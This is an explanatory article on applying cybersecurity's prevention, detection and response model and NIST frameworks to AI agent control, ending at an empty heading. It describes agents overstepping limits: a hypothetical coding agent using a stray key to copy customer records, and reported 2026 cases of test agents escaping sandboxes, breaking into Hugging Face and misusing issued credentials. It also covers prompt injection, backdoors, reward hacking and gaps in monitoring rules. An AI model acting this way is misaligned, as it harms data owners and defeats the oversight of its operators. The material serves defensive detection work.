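# What AI agent safety can learn from cybersecurity's division into prevention, detection and response

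## What do prevention, detection and response mean for a computer network and for an AI agent?

Cybersecurity is the work of protecting computers, networks and the data on them from people who have no right to use them. Practitioners commonly divide this work into prevention, detection and response. Prevention means making a harmful action impossible or less likely before anyone tries it. Detection means noticing that a harmful action is under way or has already happened. Response means stopping the activity, limiting the damage, investigating, and getting the service running again.

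People who run AI agents have also begun to use the terms prevention, detection and response. An AI agent is an AI model with access to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction. Agents can do damage that nobody asked for. After the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies said that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations and websites, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*. Security teams have decades of experience with unwanted activity inside networks, so it is natural to borrow their approach. How well it works for agents depends on what each function involves in the two settings, which two small invented cases illustrate.

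### A stolen password

Suppose an employee in a sales department receives an email that looks like a notice from the IT desk. She follows its link and types her password into a fake login page. The next night somebody logs in with it, reads customer files and changes the bank details on an invoice. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists fraud through phished accounts among its ordinary examples of an incident.

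Prevention is anything that might have stopped the login or made it useless. The company could have taught its staff to recognise such emails, or required a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. It could also have limited the sales account to sales files, so that the account had no access to the invoice system. Security people call this last measure least privilege, which means giving an account only the access its work requires.

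Detection begins once the login has succeeded. The login system logs a connection to a sales employee's account at three in the morning from a country where she has never worked. The mismatch triggers a rule that raises an alert, an automatic notice that activity may deserve investigation. An analyst in the security operations center (SOC), the team that watches the organisation's systems, rings the employee and learns that she was asleep at the time.

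The response starts when the analyst locks the account and closes the open session. The analyst then escalates the case by passing it to someone with the authority to decide what happens next. The team works out what the intruder read and changed, corrects the bank details, warns the customers and gives the employee a new password.

### A key that nobody handed over

In the second case, an engineer at a software company asks a coding agent to fix a failing test. While searching the project's files, the agent finds an access key that another team left there by mistake. The key opens the live customer database. Nobody gave the agent this key or mentioned the database, but the agent uses the key to copy some customer records into its working folder, then gets the test to pass with them.

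The company could have prevented this by keeping the key out of any file the agent was allowed to read. It could also have run the agent in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) with no network route to the database. The model's developer could have trained the model to stop and ask when it finds a credential outside its task.

To detect the action, the company needs records of what the agent did. Each use of a tool can leave a log entry, and many agents also write out their reasoning as they work. A monitor, which is a program and often another AI model, reviews these records for signs of trouble. Johnson reports that Chris Painter, president of the evaluation organisation METR, told Congress in October 2026 that frontier companies had come to rely almost entirely on AI systems for this job in their test environments, because of the volume of data.

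The response would be to stop the run, revoke the key, delete the copied records and escalate to a person who can decide whether to stop other runs of the same agent.

In both cases the credential was genuine, so the login system and the database accepted it, as designed. After that, only behaviour could show that something was wrong. Behaviour is harder to judge in the second case. A login from abroad in the middle of the night looks odd to anyone, but coding agents routinely read files and query databases, so only somebody who knows the task can tell that this query didn't belong in it.

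### Six official functions

Security has a widely used official vocabulary for all this. NIST (2024) published version 2.0 of its Cybersecurity Framework, a catalogue of the results that a security programme should achieve, which leaves the methods to each organisation. The framework has six functions:

- Govern: the organisation sets, communicates and monitors its strategy and policy for cybersecurity risk.
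- Identify: it understands its current risks, which requires knowing what hardware, software, data and suppliers it has.
- Protect: it uses safeguards to manage those risks.
- Detect: it finds and analyses possible attacks and compromises.
- Respond: it acts on an incident that it has detected.
- Recover: it restores the assets and operations that the incident affected.

Prevention, detection and response map fairly easily onto NIST's six functions. Prevention corresponds to Protect and depends on Identify, since an organization can't protect a database it has forgotten about. Detection corresponds to Detect, and response in the everyday sense covers both Respond and Recover. Govern applies to all three, so NIST lists it both among the functions that help prevent and prepare for incidents and among those that help discover and manage them.

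NIST's Protect function does not match prevention exactly, because it includes lowering the impact of an attack as well as its likelihood. In a plain-language companion guide, NIST (2024) puts regular backups under Protect. A backup does not keep anyone out, but it counts as protection because the organisation has to make it beforehand. Similarly, somebody must build and test a switch that ends an agent's run before it is needed, even though pressing it is response. For the same reason, NIST advises organisations to work on all six functions at once. They govern, identify, protect and detect continuously, and keep the means to respond and recover ready.

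The table puts the two cases side by side.

| Function | NIST functions | Computer network | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Identify, Protect | Access limits, second login factor, staff training | Permissions, sandboxes, safety training |
| Detection | Detect | Logs, alert rules, analysts in the SOC | Logs of tool use, written reasoning, monitors |
| Response | Respond, Recover | Locking accounts, removing the intruder, restoring from backups | Stopping runs, revoking access, escalation |

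### The entry with no counterpart

Most of the entries for agents have an obvious counterpart in the column for networks. Permissions are a form of access limit, and revoking an agent's key is much like locking an employee's account. Safety training has no such counterpart. A developer uses examples and feedback to adjust the model itself so that it becomes less inclined to take harmful actions, and a security team cannot do this to its attackers. Organisations have "no direct control over the tactics and techniques used by their adversaries", Nelson and colleagues write. Their guide, like the rest of the field, treats attackers' behaviour as something defenders cannot change and deals with everything else.

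The closest equivalent in security is staff training, which NIST places under Protect. But the company in the first case trains the saleswoman, who is the intruder's victim, and has no way to train the intruder. The same difference applies to instructions. Telling an agent the limits of its task is an ordinary and sensible precaution, while asking intruders to stay out of the payroll system would be pointless.

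Training therefore gives the operator of an agent a means of prevention that no network defender has had. It is unclear how far the operator can rely on it, because training only changes how likely a model is to act in one way or another, whereas a developer can read a firewall rule and see what it blocks. US agencies published guidance on agent incidents in October 2026. Their technical controls include least privilege, strict lists of permitted network destinations and clear instructions to the agent, but nothing on training the model to behave well. They also advise operators to expect that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". The guidance may omit training only because its subject was the handling of incidents, but the advice still amounts to designing the other controls as if the training might fail.

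### Hijacked agents and uninstructed ones

In the case of the database key, the agent acted without anyone's instruction. An outsider could have obtained the same records by planting an instruction in the project's files for any AI that read them to fetch the customer records, and the agent might have obeyed. Hiding instructions in material that an agent will read is called prompt injection. An attacker can also tamper with the model itself so that it misbehaves in response to a chosen trigger, which is called a backdoor. The logs could look nearly identical whether the agent was hijacked or acted on its own, even though the causes are very different.

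*AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented at a NIST workshop in May 2026, proposed two categories of incident. In the first, the AI is attacked, as in prompt injection or model theft. In the second, the AI causes harm through misuse or malfunction. The second category includes both criminals using a model to plan a crime and reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well on a task without doing what its designers wanted. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026), presented at the same workshop, listed the roles that AI might play in a cybersecurity incident: a victim, a deceiver, or a force multiplier for attacker or defender. That list has no obvious place for an agent that works for neither side.

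By October, after the summer's escapes, NIST had written guidance for this missing case with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The guidance is voluntary and mainly addresses organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with limited supervision. Its ten practices follow five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report.

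The agencies write "super intelligence (SI)" where they used to write AI because Executive Order 14434, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026, told executive agencies to make that substitution in their documents. Technology companies generally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, but the order defines SI as whatever US law already defines as AI, as Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. The law firm Wiley likewise concluded in its alert *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that the order changed the terminology without changing the range of technologies that federal law covers. An "SI agent" is therefore any AI agent, however capable it is.

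### Control incidents and near-misses

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines its central term, the control incident, as an occurrence in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise "explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures". The operator must have imposed them either to mark out the intended task or to ensure human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the agent to take the action. An incident counts whether it happens during development, testing or use, and whether or not it affects anyone outside the organisation.

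A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so". The agencies want operators to pay attention to near-misses because these events can reveal weak controls before any harm is done.

The database key case shows how the definition applies. If the agent finds the key and copies the records, that is a control incident, provided the action is significant. The company does not need a written rule about this database, since an implicit limit is enough. If the agent tries the key but it expired last week, the event is most naturally a near-miss. If the engineer told the agent to use the key, the action was instructed, and the company should take the matter up with the engineer. If an outsider's planted sentence sent the agent to the database, the agencies also treat the action as instructed, but by an adversary, so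 the injection does not count as the primary cause of a control incident.

Some cases will remain open to argument, partly because the agencies give no threshold for "significant" and leave a severity scale to future work. An engineer who tells an agent to get the test working by any means has arguably directed a wide range of actions. A hijacked agent might also go beyond the planted instructions. In its own announcement, NSA (2026) described control incidents more loosely, as significant actions with real-world impacts outside the user's intent. A hijacked agent would seem to qualify under that wording, while a breach that never left a test environment might not. The joint definition is more useful because it makes clear who, if anyone, gave the order.

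### Source and target

A control incident differs from a cybersecurity incident that happens to involve an AI. NIST, NSA and CISA name a control incident for its source, the AI, and a cybersecurity incident for its target, the affected computer system or data. US law defines a cybersecurity incident as an event that jeopardizes, without lawful authority, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a computer system, or that violates or imminently threatens to violate the law or security policy.

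A control incident is defined by where the action came from and a cybersecurity incident by what it struck, so a single event can be both. An agent that breaks into another company's servers without instruction causes both. The intruder with the stolen password and the outsider who hijacked the coding agent caused only cybersecurity incidents. The agencies also describe control incidents that may involve no break-in, such as an agent making unauthorised payments, contacting outsiders without permission or moving physical machinery.

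Whether the threat comes from outside or from the agent itself matters most for the response. After a hijacking, the defenders need to shut out the attacker, find the planted text and learn what else it reached. An uninstructed action involves no attacker, and its cause lies in the model, its training and the task. Removing one stray key will therefore not fix the problem, because another copy of the agent with a similar task may well do the same thing. But the company controls the agent and can, at least in principle, halt it, read its records and change how it works, which the sales department could not do with the stranger who had its password.

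## Why did security stop relying on prevention alone?

In the 1990s, companies that connected their networks to the internet defended them mainly at the edge, an approach called perimeter defence. A firewall, which filters the traffic between two networks, separated a company's machines from the internet, and the company largely trusted traffic between the machines behind it. This works as long as attackers stay outside and the firewall can distinguish their traffic from the staff's.

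Winn Schwartau, an American security writer, called reliance on prevention alone "fortress mentality" and listed the ordinary ways it fails. Administrators do not know every route into their own network. They install good products badly, or switch a control off for maintenance and forget to turn it back on. They connect the network to partner companies whose security they cannot judge. New flaws appear daily, and patches take time to install and do not always work. Even a thorough test measures the network's defenses only at the time of the test.

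### From the perimeter to assume breach

By 1997, a subgroup of the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, which advised the US government, had listed prevention, detection and response among four basic components of network security. The committee's task force PSTF later based a study partly on that list.

The cryptographer Bruce Schneier took the idea to business readers with his book *Secrets and Lies* (2000). In *A Personal Message from the Author*, he recalled that he used to think of security as avoiding threats, so a defender who failed to avoid one had lost. In April 1999, in what he called an epiphany, he concluded that security was a kind of risk management, that detection and response mattered as much as prevention, and that the real aim was to shorten the time an organisation is exposed. In the book's preface, he drew the practical conclusion that security is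 a process, not a product. A company can buy a firewall and leave it running, but it needs people to keep detecting and responding to attacks.

Schneier (2001) later borrowed a military axiom that a determined attacker can eventually defeat any static defence. He wrote that the British flew out to meet the German air force in the Second World War, while the French waited at the Maginot Line. Schneier had a commercial interest in this argument, since he had co-founded Counterpane, which sold network monitoring. But he still held the view in his foreword to the book's anniversary edition, where he called the chapter on protection, detection and response the most important part.

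In the 2010s, Microsoft put the idea into practice for its cloud services under the name "assume breach", designing defences on the premise that an attacker is already inside or will get in. One group of engineers, the red team, attacked the company's live systems as an outsider would, and another, the blue team, had to notice the attack and stop it. Microsoft assumed the red team would get in and used the exercises to test what happened afterwards, including how long the blue team took to detect the intrusion and recover from it.

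Zero trust applies the same premise to access. *Zero Trust Architecture*, which NIST published in 2020 as Special Publication 800-207, drops the assumption that a user or machine deserves trust because it is on the company's own network. The system instead decides separately on each connection to a resource, based on who is asking, from what device, and what the organisation's policy allows. An intruder who controls a salesperson's laptop must then pass another check to reach the invoice system. Zero trust is still largely prevention, with the barriers moved from the edge of the network to the individual resources, but each check also leaves a record that defenders can use to detect misuse.

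### How long intruders went unnoticed

The security company Mandiant investigates breaches for its clients and publishes yearly figures on them in *M-Trends*. In its 2011 investigations, the median time between an intruder's entry and detection, known as dwell time, was 416 days. Only 6% of the victims had discovered the breach themselves, and the rest learned of it from an outside body. Many of these companies had spent heavily on defence. But the attackers used valid credentials in every case, and only 54% of the compromised machines had malware on them. A company that looked only for malware or for users without valid credentials would have missed much of the activity.

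The figures have improved greatly since then. The 2012 figures come from Help Net Security's *Mandiant threat report on advanced targeted attacks*. *A Look at the Mandiant M-Trends 2016 Report* (Bruneau, 2016) quotes the 2015 median, and the figures for the two latest years come from Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026).

| Year of the cases | Median dwell time | Share of victims who first heard from an outside body |
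|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 416 days | 94% |
| 2012 | 243 days | 63% |
| 2015 | 146 days | – |
| 2024 | 11 days | 43% |
| 2025 | 14 days | 34% |

In 2025 the victims found 52% of the breaches themselves, and in the remaining 14% the attackers announced themselves.

The fall from 416 days to 14 overstates the defenders' progress, because the mix of cases changed. The 2011 figures rest mainly on criminal and economic-espionage cases, while the 2025 cases include many ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock up or steal data and demand payment. These criminals have to contact their victims to get paid, and in 44% of ransomware cases that was how the victim learned of the attack. A growing share of ransomware shortens the median even if defenders don't improve. Intruders who want to stay hidden can still do so for months. The 2025 median was 122 days both for espionage and for cases of North Korean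 IT workers, who take jobs at foreign companies under false identities. Intrusions involving one stealthy program, BRICKSTORM, lasted 393 days on average.

The share of breaches that victims found themselves rose from 6% to 52%. Ransomware explains this rise less easily, because a ransom note tends to arrive before victims discover the breach on their own. Organisations seem to have become much better at watching their networks. However, all these figures cover only intrusions that somebody eventually noticed and Mandiant investigated.

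### Schwartau's rule

How fast do detection and response have to be? Schwartau (1998), in *Time-based security explained*, offered formulas for this, and he later told readers of Times Higher Education that he and a colleague had worked out the idea on bar napkins in Warsaw while their hosts were running five hours late. The basic rule is

P > D + R

where P is the time a barrier resists, D the time defenders need to detect the attack and R the time they need to respond.

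The rule follows from putting everything on one clock. Suppose an attacker starts work on the barrier at time zero. The barrier gives way at time P. The defenders notice at time D and have stopped the attack by time D + R. They win if D + R comes before P. If it comes later, the attacker has a period of free access, which Schwartau calls exposure:

E = D + R − P

Schwartau's own examples set P to zero. In one, a robber smashes a jeweller's window with a hammer in an instant. The alarm detects this within a second, and robbers reckon on about two minutes before the police come. Exposure is therefore 121 seconds, and the jeweller risks losing whatever a robber can carry off in that time. In his network example, detection takes 10 seconds, notifying someone takes two minutes, and that person needs five minutes to reach a keyboard and two more to fix the problem. An attacker therefore has unlimited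 access for 9 minutes and 10 seconds. Schwartau wrote that his audiences groaned when he put them to this test, and he considered the five minutes generous.

The same arithmetic works for an AI agent. Suppose a company runs a coding agent in a sandbox, and its tests suggest that the agent would need 40 hours to escape. Staff review the logs once a day, so D is at most 24 hours. After finding a problem, they need 6 hours to reach the right person, end the run and revoke the agent's keys. Detection and response together take at most 30 hours, which is less than 40, so the sandbox is adequate.

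Now the company switches to a more capable model that can escape the sandbox in 2 hours. With everything else unchanged, exposure is now 24 + 6 − 2 = 28 hours. Even an instant response after the daily review would leave 22 hours of exposure. The company must either strengthen the sandbox or get the combined detection and response time below 2 hours. An automatic monitor that raises an alert within 10 minutes would be enough if someone on call can end the run within the following hour.

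In this rule, D starts when the attack on the barrier starts, so the defenders need a sensor on the barrier itself. If the first sensor is behind the barrier, they cannot notice the attack before time P, and no response is fast enough to satisfy the rule. For the coding agent, the company would have to record failed attempts to leave the sandbox as well as activity in the customer database.

P is also the hardest of the three times to measure. A safe-maker can time how long a torch takes to cut through steel, but nobody could make a comparable measurement for networks, so Schwartau set P to zero for them. An agent's operator is somewhat better placed, because they can have the same agent try to break out of the sandbox in a controlled test. The average time from such a test could still mislead, because if the operator runs a thousand copies, the time that matters is the fastest copy's.

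### Actions that nobody can take back

An agent can send a confidential file to an outsider, or delete records that have no backup, in less than a second. Once the agent has access and issues the command, P is practically zero, while D + R is always more than zero, so the defenders will be too late to stop it. If the action is also irreversible, they cannot repair the damage afterward, so only controls that act beforehand are useful. The operator can block the action or require a person's approval for it.

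An approval step blocks an action until somebody approves it, and a compulsory delay blocks it for a set time. If the storage system holds every deletion for 48 hours, then P = 48, and the company with the daily log review again has enough time to detect a problem and respond. Backups and version histories also make otherwise irreversible actions reversible.

Detection and response can deal with an action unless it is both fast and irreversible. If an agent overwrites a settings file that has a version history, staff can restore the old version the next morning. In the earlier case of the stray database key, the company can delete the copied customer records as long as they stay on its machines. It could not reverse the leak if the agent posted them on a public website, so it needs to block the upload even if it allows the copying.

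Six security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom recommend a test of this kind in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May. They advise operators to classify an agent's possible actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to require a person's approval before any high-impact action. Their examples of actions that may need a checkpoint are system resets, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records. They also want the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval. However, an agent that must wait for a person loses much of the speed that made it attractive.

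### Prevention still pays

Schwartau set P to zero as a cautious assumption. Spending money on barriers would be pointless if P really were zero, but a barrier of unknown strength may still be a strong one. Mandiant's figures don't measure how much prevention achieves, because its investigators see only the attacks that got through, not those stopped by, for example, a second login factor.

Direct measurements of basic controls are more informative. Researchers at Microsoft estimated in 2023 that a second login factor (multi-factor authentication) cut the risk of compromise by about 99% among the business accounts they studied. The reduction was almost as large for accounts whose passwords had already leaked. Microsoft sells the login system, so its estimate may be too high. Even if it is much too high, a second factor would still be worth its cost, because investigating all the break-ins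 it prevents would be expensive for any security operations center.

Mandiant's cases offer weaker evidence of the same pattern. Email phishing fell from 14% of intrusions in 2024 to 6% in 2025, a decline that *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) linked to better automated controls. These are shares of the breaches Mandiant investigated, so they do not show how many attacks the controls stopped. Attackers also offset part of the decline in email phishing by changing their methods. Voice phishing, in which the attacker talks to the victim, rose to 11%, and some groups use it to get around multi-factor authentication.

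Response also depends on prevention. According to Kutscher, ransomware groups in 2025 systematically attacked their victims' backups and the systems that manage user identities. If intruders delete a company's backups, it cannot restore anything, however well it has rehearsed, so it has to keep intruders away from the backups. Mandiant recommends storing copies separately from the main network, either offline or in a form that nobody can alter. Organisations also need to keep evidence long enough to investigate an intrusion. Many keep logs for 90 days, which doesn't help them work out how an intruder got in 393 days ago.

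The "assume breach" principle is therefore a good argument for not relying entirely on one barrier and for deciding in advance what happens when that barrier fails, but a poor argument for cutting prevention.

### Assume breach for AI agents

Japan's AI Safety Institute applied this reasoning to AI in its January 2026 *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response*, which starts from the premise that "incidents are inevitable". A footnote explains that organisations used to stress preventive controls in computer security, then recognised that they could not stop every attack, and now need "detective controls", a term that here includes limiting the damage. The book adds a reason specific to AI that doesn't involve attackers. An AI system makes its own decisions and may change its behaviour while running, so its designers cannot identify every risk in advance.

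The institute proposes judging an AI system by two properties. Observability is how well staff can follow the system's decisions and data as it runs. Controllability is how far they can limit the effects when something goes wrong, preferably by stopping only the faulty part. The two depend on each other. Staff who can stop a system but can't see which part has failed will tend to shut down all of it, which may be disruptive enough to make them hesitate.

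In one of the institute's hypothetical cases, an agent that plans production and shipments reads an outside report containing a planted instruction and orders a shipment that nobody authorised. In the bad version, the warehouse line starts up at night and finishes the shipment before staff notice. In the good version, software detects the abnormal command in the report and blocks the order, while the agent's other work continues. The institute uses this case to illustrate observability and controllability, but the good outcome depends just as much on timing. If the software had found the command an hour after the goods left, the company would have learned the cause of its loss too late to prevent it. The case therefore supports a check before shipment, as with any action that is hard to reverse.

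In the May guidance, the six agencies advise organisations to assume that agents "may behave unexpectedly" until security practices and standards mature, and to plan accordingly, "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". The agencies do not rank these aims above prevention, and much of their advice is preventive, such as using agents only for low-risk tasks, never giving them broad access, and issuing credentials that expire when the job is done.

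Other recommendations make sense only if the preventive ones might fail. The agencies say operators should run agents without write access to the logs, so that a misbehaving agent cannot erase the record of what it did. Operators should also keep earlier versions of the agent that they can restore, and set rules that automatically cut an agent's permissions when it does something unexpected. The agencies refer readers to NIST's zero trust guide and ask operators to check identity and permissions again at each request. They also recommend regularly testing whether an agent can get past its safeguards, which is the nearest thing an operator has to a measurement of P.

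D may be harder to keep short for agents than for human intruders. The agencies warn that agents can work faster than people can monitor them. In their hypothetical example, a procurement agent has far too much access, and an attacker exploits this to change contracts and approve payments. No alert goes off, and the logs look legitimate because a trusted agent performed every step. As with the stray database key, only the agent's behaviour could reveal the problem.

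### Less time to respond

Outside attackers now use agents as well, which leaves defenders with less time. CISA's alert *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (30 November 2026) reported numerous intrusions in which attackers used AI agents to automate parts of the work. The victims included federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. According to CISA, the attackers use the same techniques and exploit the same weaknesses as before, but they work faster and reach more organisations.

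Some human criminals had already become too fast for a response that depends on people. One group often breaks in and hands the access to a second group, which does the serious damage. Kutscher reported that the median time between break-in and hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. In 2022 an analyst who saw a minor alert in the morning could often deal with it before the second group arrived, but 22 seconds is too short for an analyst to do that.

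Much of CISA's advice is to strengthen the barriers by installing patches promptly, using phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication, limiting each account's permissions and dividing the network into segments. This follows from the finding that attackers' techniques are unchanged, since a patch stops a fast attacker as well as a slow one. But patching does not help against flaws that attackers exploit before a patch exists. Mandiant estimates that this is now typical, with exploitation beginning on average seven days before the patch is released.

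To shorten the response, CISA wants organisations to name people who may carry out "preapproved and tested containment actions" during an incident. Eddy (2026) summed this up as advance authorisation in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*. Zurier (2026) reported in *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* that the FBI followed on 1 December with Countershift, a six-step approach that also aims to speed up response. Schwartau had recommended much the same to network administrators. He advised them to get management to agree beforehand that under condition A the administrator takes reaction B first and calls the managers and lawyers afterwards. Preapproval shortens R by removing the time spent looking for someone with authority and arguing about the consequences.

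CISA wrote its alert about other people's agents, but a company can preapprove containment of its own agents in the same way, for instance by letting the on-call engineer end any run and revoke any key. Testing these measures matters as much as approving them. Ending a trial run does almost no harm, but stopping an agent halfway through moving a live database may leave the data in a worse state than letting it finish.

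## How is a good detection built, and can the same method work for agents?

A security team cannot begin even a well-rehearsed response until an alert goes off. Detection engineering is the work of designing, testing, maintaining and eventually retiring the rules that raise these alerts. A rule is usually a short search that runs continuously over telemetry, which is the record of activity such as logins, network connections and the programs each machine starts.

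*How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, by Virkud, Inam and colleagues, reproduces a rule for catching intruders who erase evidence of their activity. It raises an alert when somebody runs the Windows program for managing event logs with an argument that begins with "cl", short for "clear". Two more lines exclude commands containing text that appears when administrators clear logs for legitimate reasons. The rule is only four lines long, and the hard part is knowing that log-clearing is worth looking for, that the machines record it, and that the exclusions don't let intruders through.

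### Signals that are costly to change

After catching an intruder, a team can write rules from whatever the intruder left behind, such as a malicious file or the address it connected to. These rules quickly become outdated. The security analyst David Bianco explained why in *The Pyramid of Pain* (2013), which ranks signals by how much trouble defenders cause an attacker by acting on them. The table lists the signals from the bottom of the pyramid to the top.

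| Signal | What the attacker must do to change it |
|---|---|
| Hash (digital fingerprint) of a file | Alter a single bit of the file |
| IP address | Switch to another address, with almost no effort |
| Domain name | Register a new one and wait up to a day or two |
| Traces on the network or a machine | Work out what gave the tool away and fix it |
| Tools | Find or write a new tool and learn to use it |
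| Tactics, techniques and procedures | Learn a new way of working |

Signals at the bottom are precise but short-lived. Behaviour, at the top, lasts longer, but harmless users may behave the same way. Teams can also search for anything statistically unusual, which doesn't require examples of earlier intrusions. MITRE (2021) cautions that this approach has traditionally produced many false positives and often gives analysts too little context to understand an alert.

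Bianco's ranking assumes an attacker who notices the defence and spends time getting round it. An AI agent acting without instructions may not know which signals its operator watches, so even a crude rule could keep working. If the agent does adapt, it may write a replacement tool in minutes, which would make the "tools" level less useful than it is against people. Rules that detect behaviour should remain more useful, because even a fast agent cannot read a customer database without connecting to it.

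### A catalogue of behaviours

The US non-profit research organisation MITRE maintains ATT&CK, the standard list of attackers' behaviours. According to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions*, work on it began in 2013 as part of a research project on detecting intruders already inside a network. ATT&CK has three layers. A tactic is an attacker's aim, such as staying in the network after a restart. A technique is a way of achieving it, such as creating a scheduled task. A procedure is what a particular group did in a real case. The version that Virkud and colleagues studied had 14 tactics and 191 techniques.

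MITRE replaced the detection notes under each technique in the catalogue with structured detection strategies (*Updates*, 2025) and later added techniques that involve AI (*Updates*, 2026). A companion catalogue, ATLAS, covers attacks on AI systems.

Both catalogues describe adversaries, but much of ATT&CK applies equally well to an agent that breaks into a server without anyone's instruction, because the server records the same events. ATT&CK is less useful for behaviour that matters only because an AI is doing it, such as cheating on a test or exchanging messages with agents that are supposed to be isolated, so an operator has to add those behaviours to the list.

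### Choosing a behaviour and finding its traces

Suppose the company in the earlier case of the stray database key wants an alert whenever an agent uses a credential that nobody issued to it.

The behaviour is worth choosing because it occurs in practice. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI reported that the agents had used login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online.

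*Context to Confidence* (Cunningham and Feffer, 2026) calls a technique ambiguous when its observable traces are not enough to establish intent. Logging in with a valid key is ambiguous in this sense. The chosen behaviour partly avoids this problem, because the company can check whether it issued a key without knowing what the agent intended.

Next, the company needs records that show the behaviour, and teams often don't check that they have them. SANS, a security training organisation, describes an analyst who searched web traffic logs for file hashes, which those logs do not contain. *Building a Detection Foundation* (Perez, 2026) reports from incident response work that organisations often rely on one source of telemetry, usually the security software on their machines. At least four sources are relevant to the stray key.

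| Record | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | The command the agent issued and the result | The key, if a script reads it from a file |
| Network records | A connection from the sandbox to the database | Which key the agent used, if the traffic is encrypted |
| Identity records | Which key opened the database, when, and from which machine | Why the agent used it |
| Written reasoning | Why the agent used the key, if it wrote that down | Anything the agent did not write down |

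Cunningham and Feffer score log sources on six measures. Three describe the source itself, namely how precise it is, how much data it produces and how promptly the data arrives. The other three are how hard the detection is to evade, how many variants of the technique the source covers, and how much it reveals about intent. Identity records would score well on most of these measures but poorly on intent, where written reasoning is strongest. The company should therefore raise the alert from identity records and use the written reasoning to investigate it.

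None of the four sources lists the credentials the company issued to each run, so the company has to create that list. It must also give each run its own credentials, because when hundreds of agents share a login, the company can't tell from the login alone which of them used it. Before the July incident, many of OpenAI's research workloads shared one credential for the server that supplied software packages.

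### Writing the rule and testing it

*Summiting the Pyramid* (Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke, 2024) recommends starting with signals that appear no matter how the attacker carries out a technique. The engineer then picks the signals most specific to malicious activity. Last, the engineer should exclude harmless cases using values that an attacker cannot easily change.

An agent could use the stray key through a command, a script or a browser, so a search for the key in the text of commands would miss some cases. All three routes end with a login to the database. The company can therefore put the rule there and raise an alert when all of these conditions hold:

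- The request comes from an agent's sandbox.
- It presents a credential.
- The credential is not on the list for that run.

The rule should include failed logins, so that it also catches near-misses such as an attempt with an expired key.

Testing a detection rule requires someone to stage the behaviour it is meant to detect. In the research behind ATT&CK, MITRE (2017) did this every few months on a section of its own corporate network with about 250 machines. A red team imitated known intruders and a blue team tried to detect them while staff carried on with their normal work. The normal work matters because a rule that performs well on a test network without users may also flag what administrators routinely do.

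The company can test its rule by placing spare keys in realistic projects and running many copies of the agent there. This is easier than MITRE's exercise in one respect, because the company has the actual agent and doesn't need people to imitate it. But a new model may behave differently, so the company must repeat the test whenever it changes models. Some runs should include legitimate logins, to check that the rule doesn't flag them.

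### Tuning, coverage and retirement

In its first week, the rule will probably raise alerts about harmless events. For example, an engineer might give the agent a new key halfway through a task, or the company might replace its keys overnight and leave the list out of date. The company can fix both problems by updating the list automatically from the system that issues credentials. It should not treat the agent's written claim that it had permission as a reason to suppress an alert, since the agent controls that text.

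The company then needs to know how much of the behaviour its rule covers. Security teams often measure coverage with a coloured chart of ATT&CK, in which a technique turns green once a rule is labelled with it. In rules collected in October 2022, Virkud and colleagues found that three commercial products covered 48% to 55% of techniques. Without the rules marked as low or medium risk, coverage fell to about 25%. Fifty-three techniques had no rule in any of the three products. In some cases this was because the activity takes place outside the customer's machines or because any rule would raise too many false alarms, so complete coverage is not a sensible target.

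A green square can also hide large gaps. Feffer (2026), in *Beyond the Heatmap*, proposes listing the distinct ways of carrying out a technique and counting how many the rules detect. If there are eight known ways and the rules detect two, coverage is 2/8. The same count for the stray-credential rule might look like this:

| Way of using a stray credential | Does the rule raise an alert? |
|---|---|
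| The agent finds a key in the project's files and uses it on the company's database | Yes |
| Another run passes on a key, and the agent uses it on the company's database | Yes |
| The agent creates an administrator key for itself | Yes, if the list includes only keys that the company approved |
| The agent finds a stranger's key online and uses it on an outside service | No, because the company's identity records do not include that login |

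The rule covers at most three of the four ways listed, and the list includes only those somebody has thought of. The last two happened at OpenAI that summer. Catching the fourth requires a second rule that covers outgoing traffic. Neither rule will detect an agent that misuses a credential it was given. OpenAI's agents did this when they set up an unauthorised message board using the shared package server credential that OpenAI had issued to them.

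Rules also break without anyone noticing, because a broken rule raises no alerts, just like a working rule that has nothing to detect. Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *Enterprise SIEMs Miss 79% of MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* reports that the security company CardinalOps found that, on average, 13% of its customers' rules could never raise an alert because of faults such as missing log fields. CardinalOps has a commercial interest in such findings. A scheduled test that uses a spare key would reveal a broken rule. If the company using the rule later adopts credentials that work only in the run they were issued for, stray keys will no longer open the database. It can then retire the rule or keep it to check that the new restriction works.

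### Events that look harmless on their own

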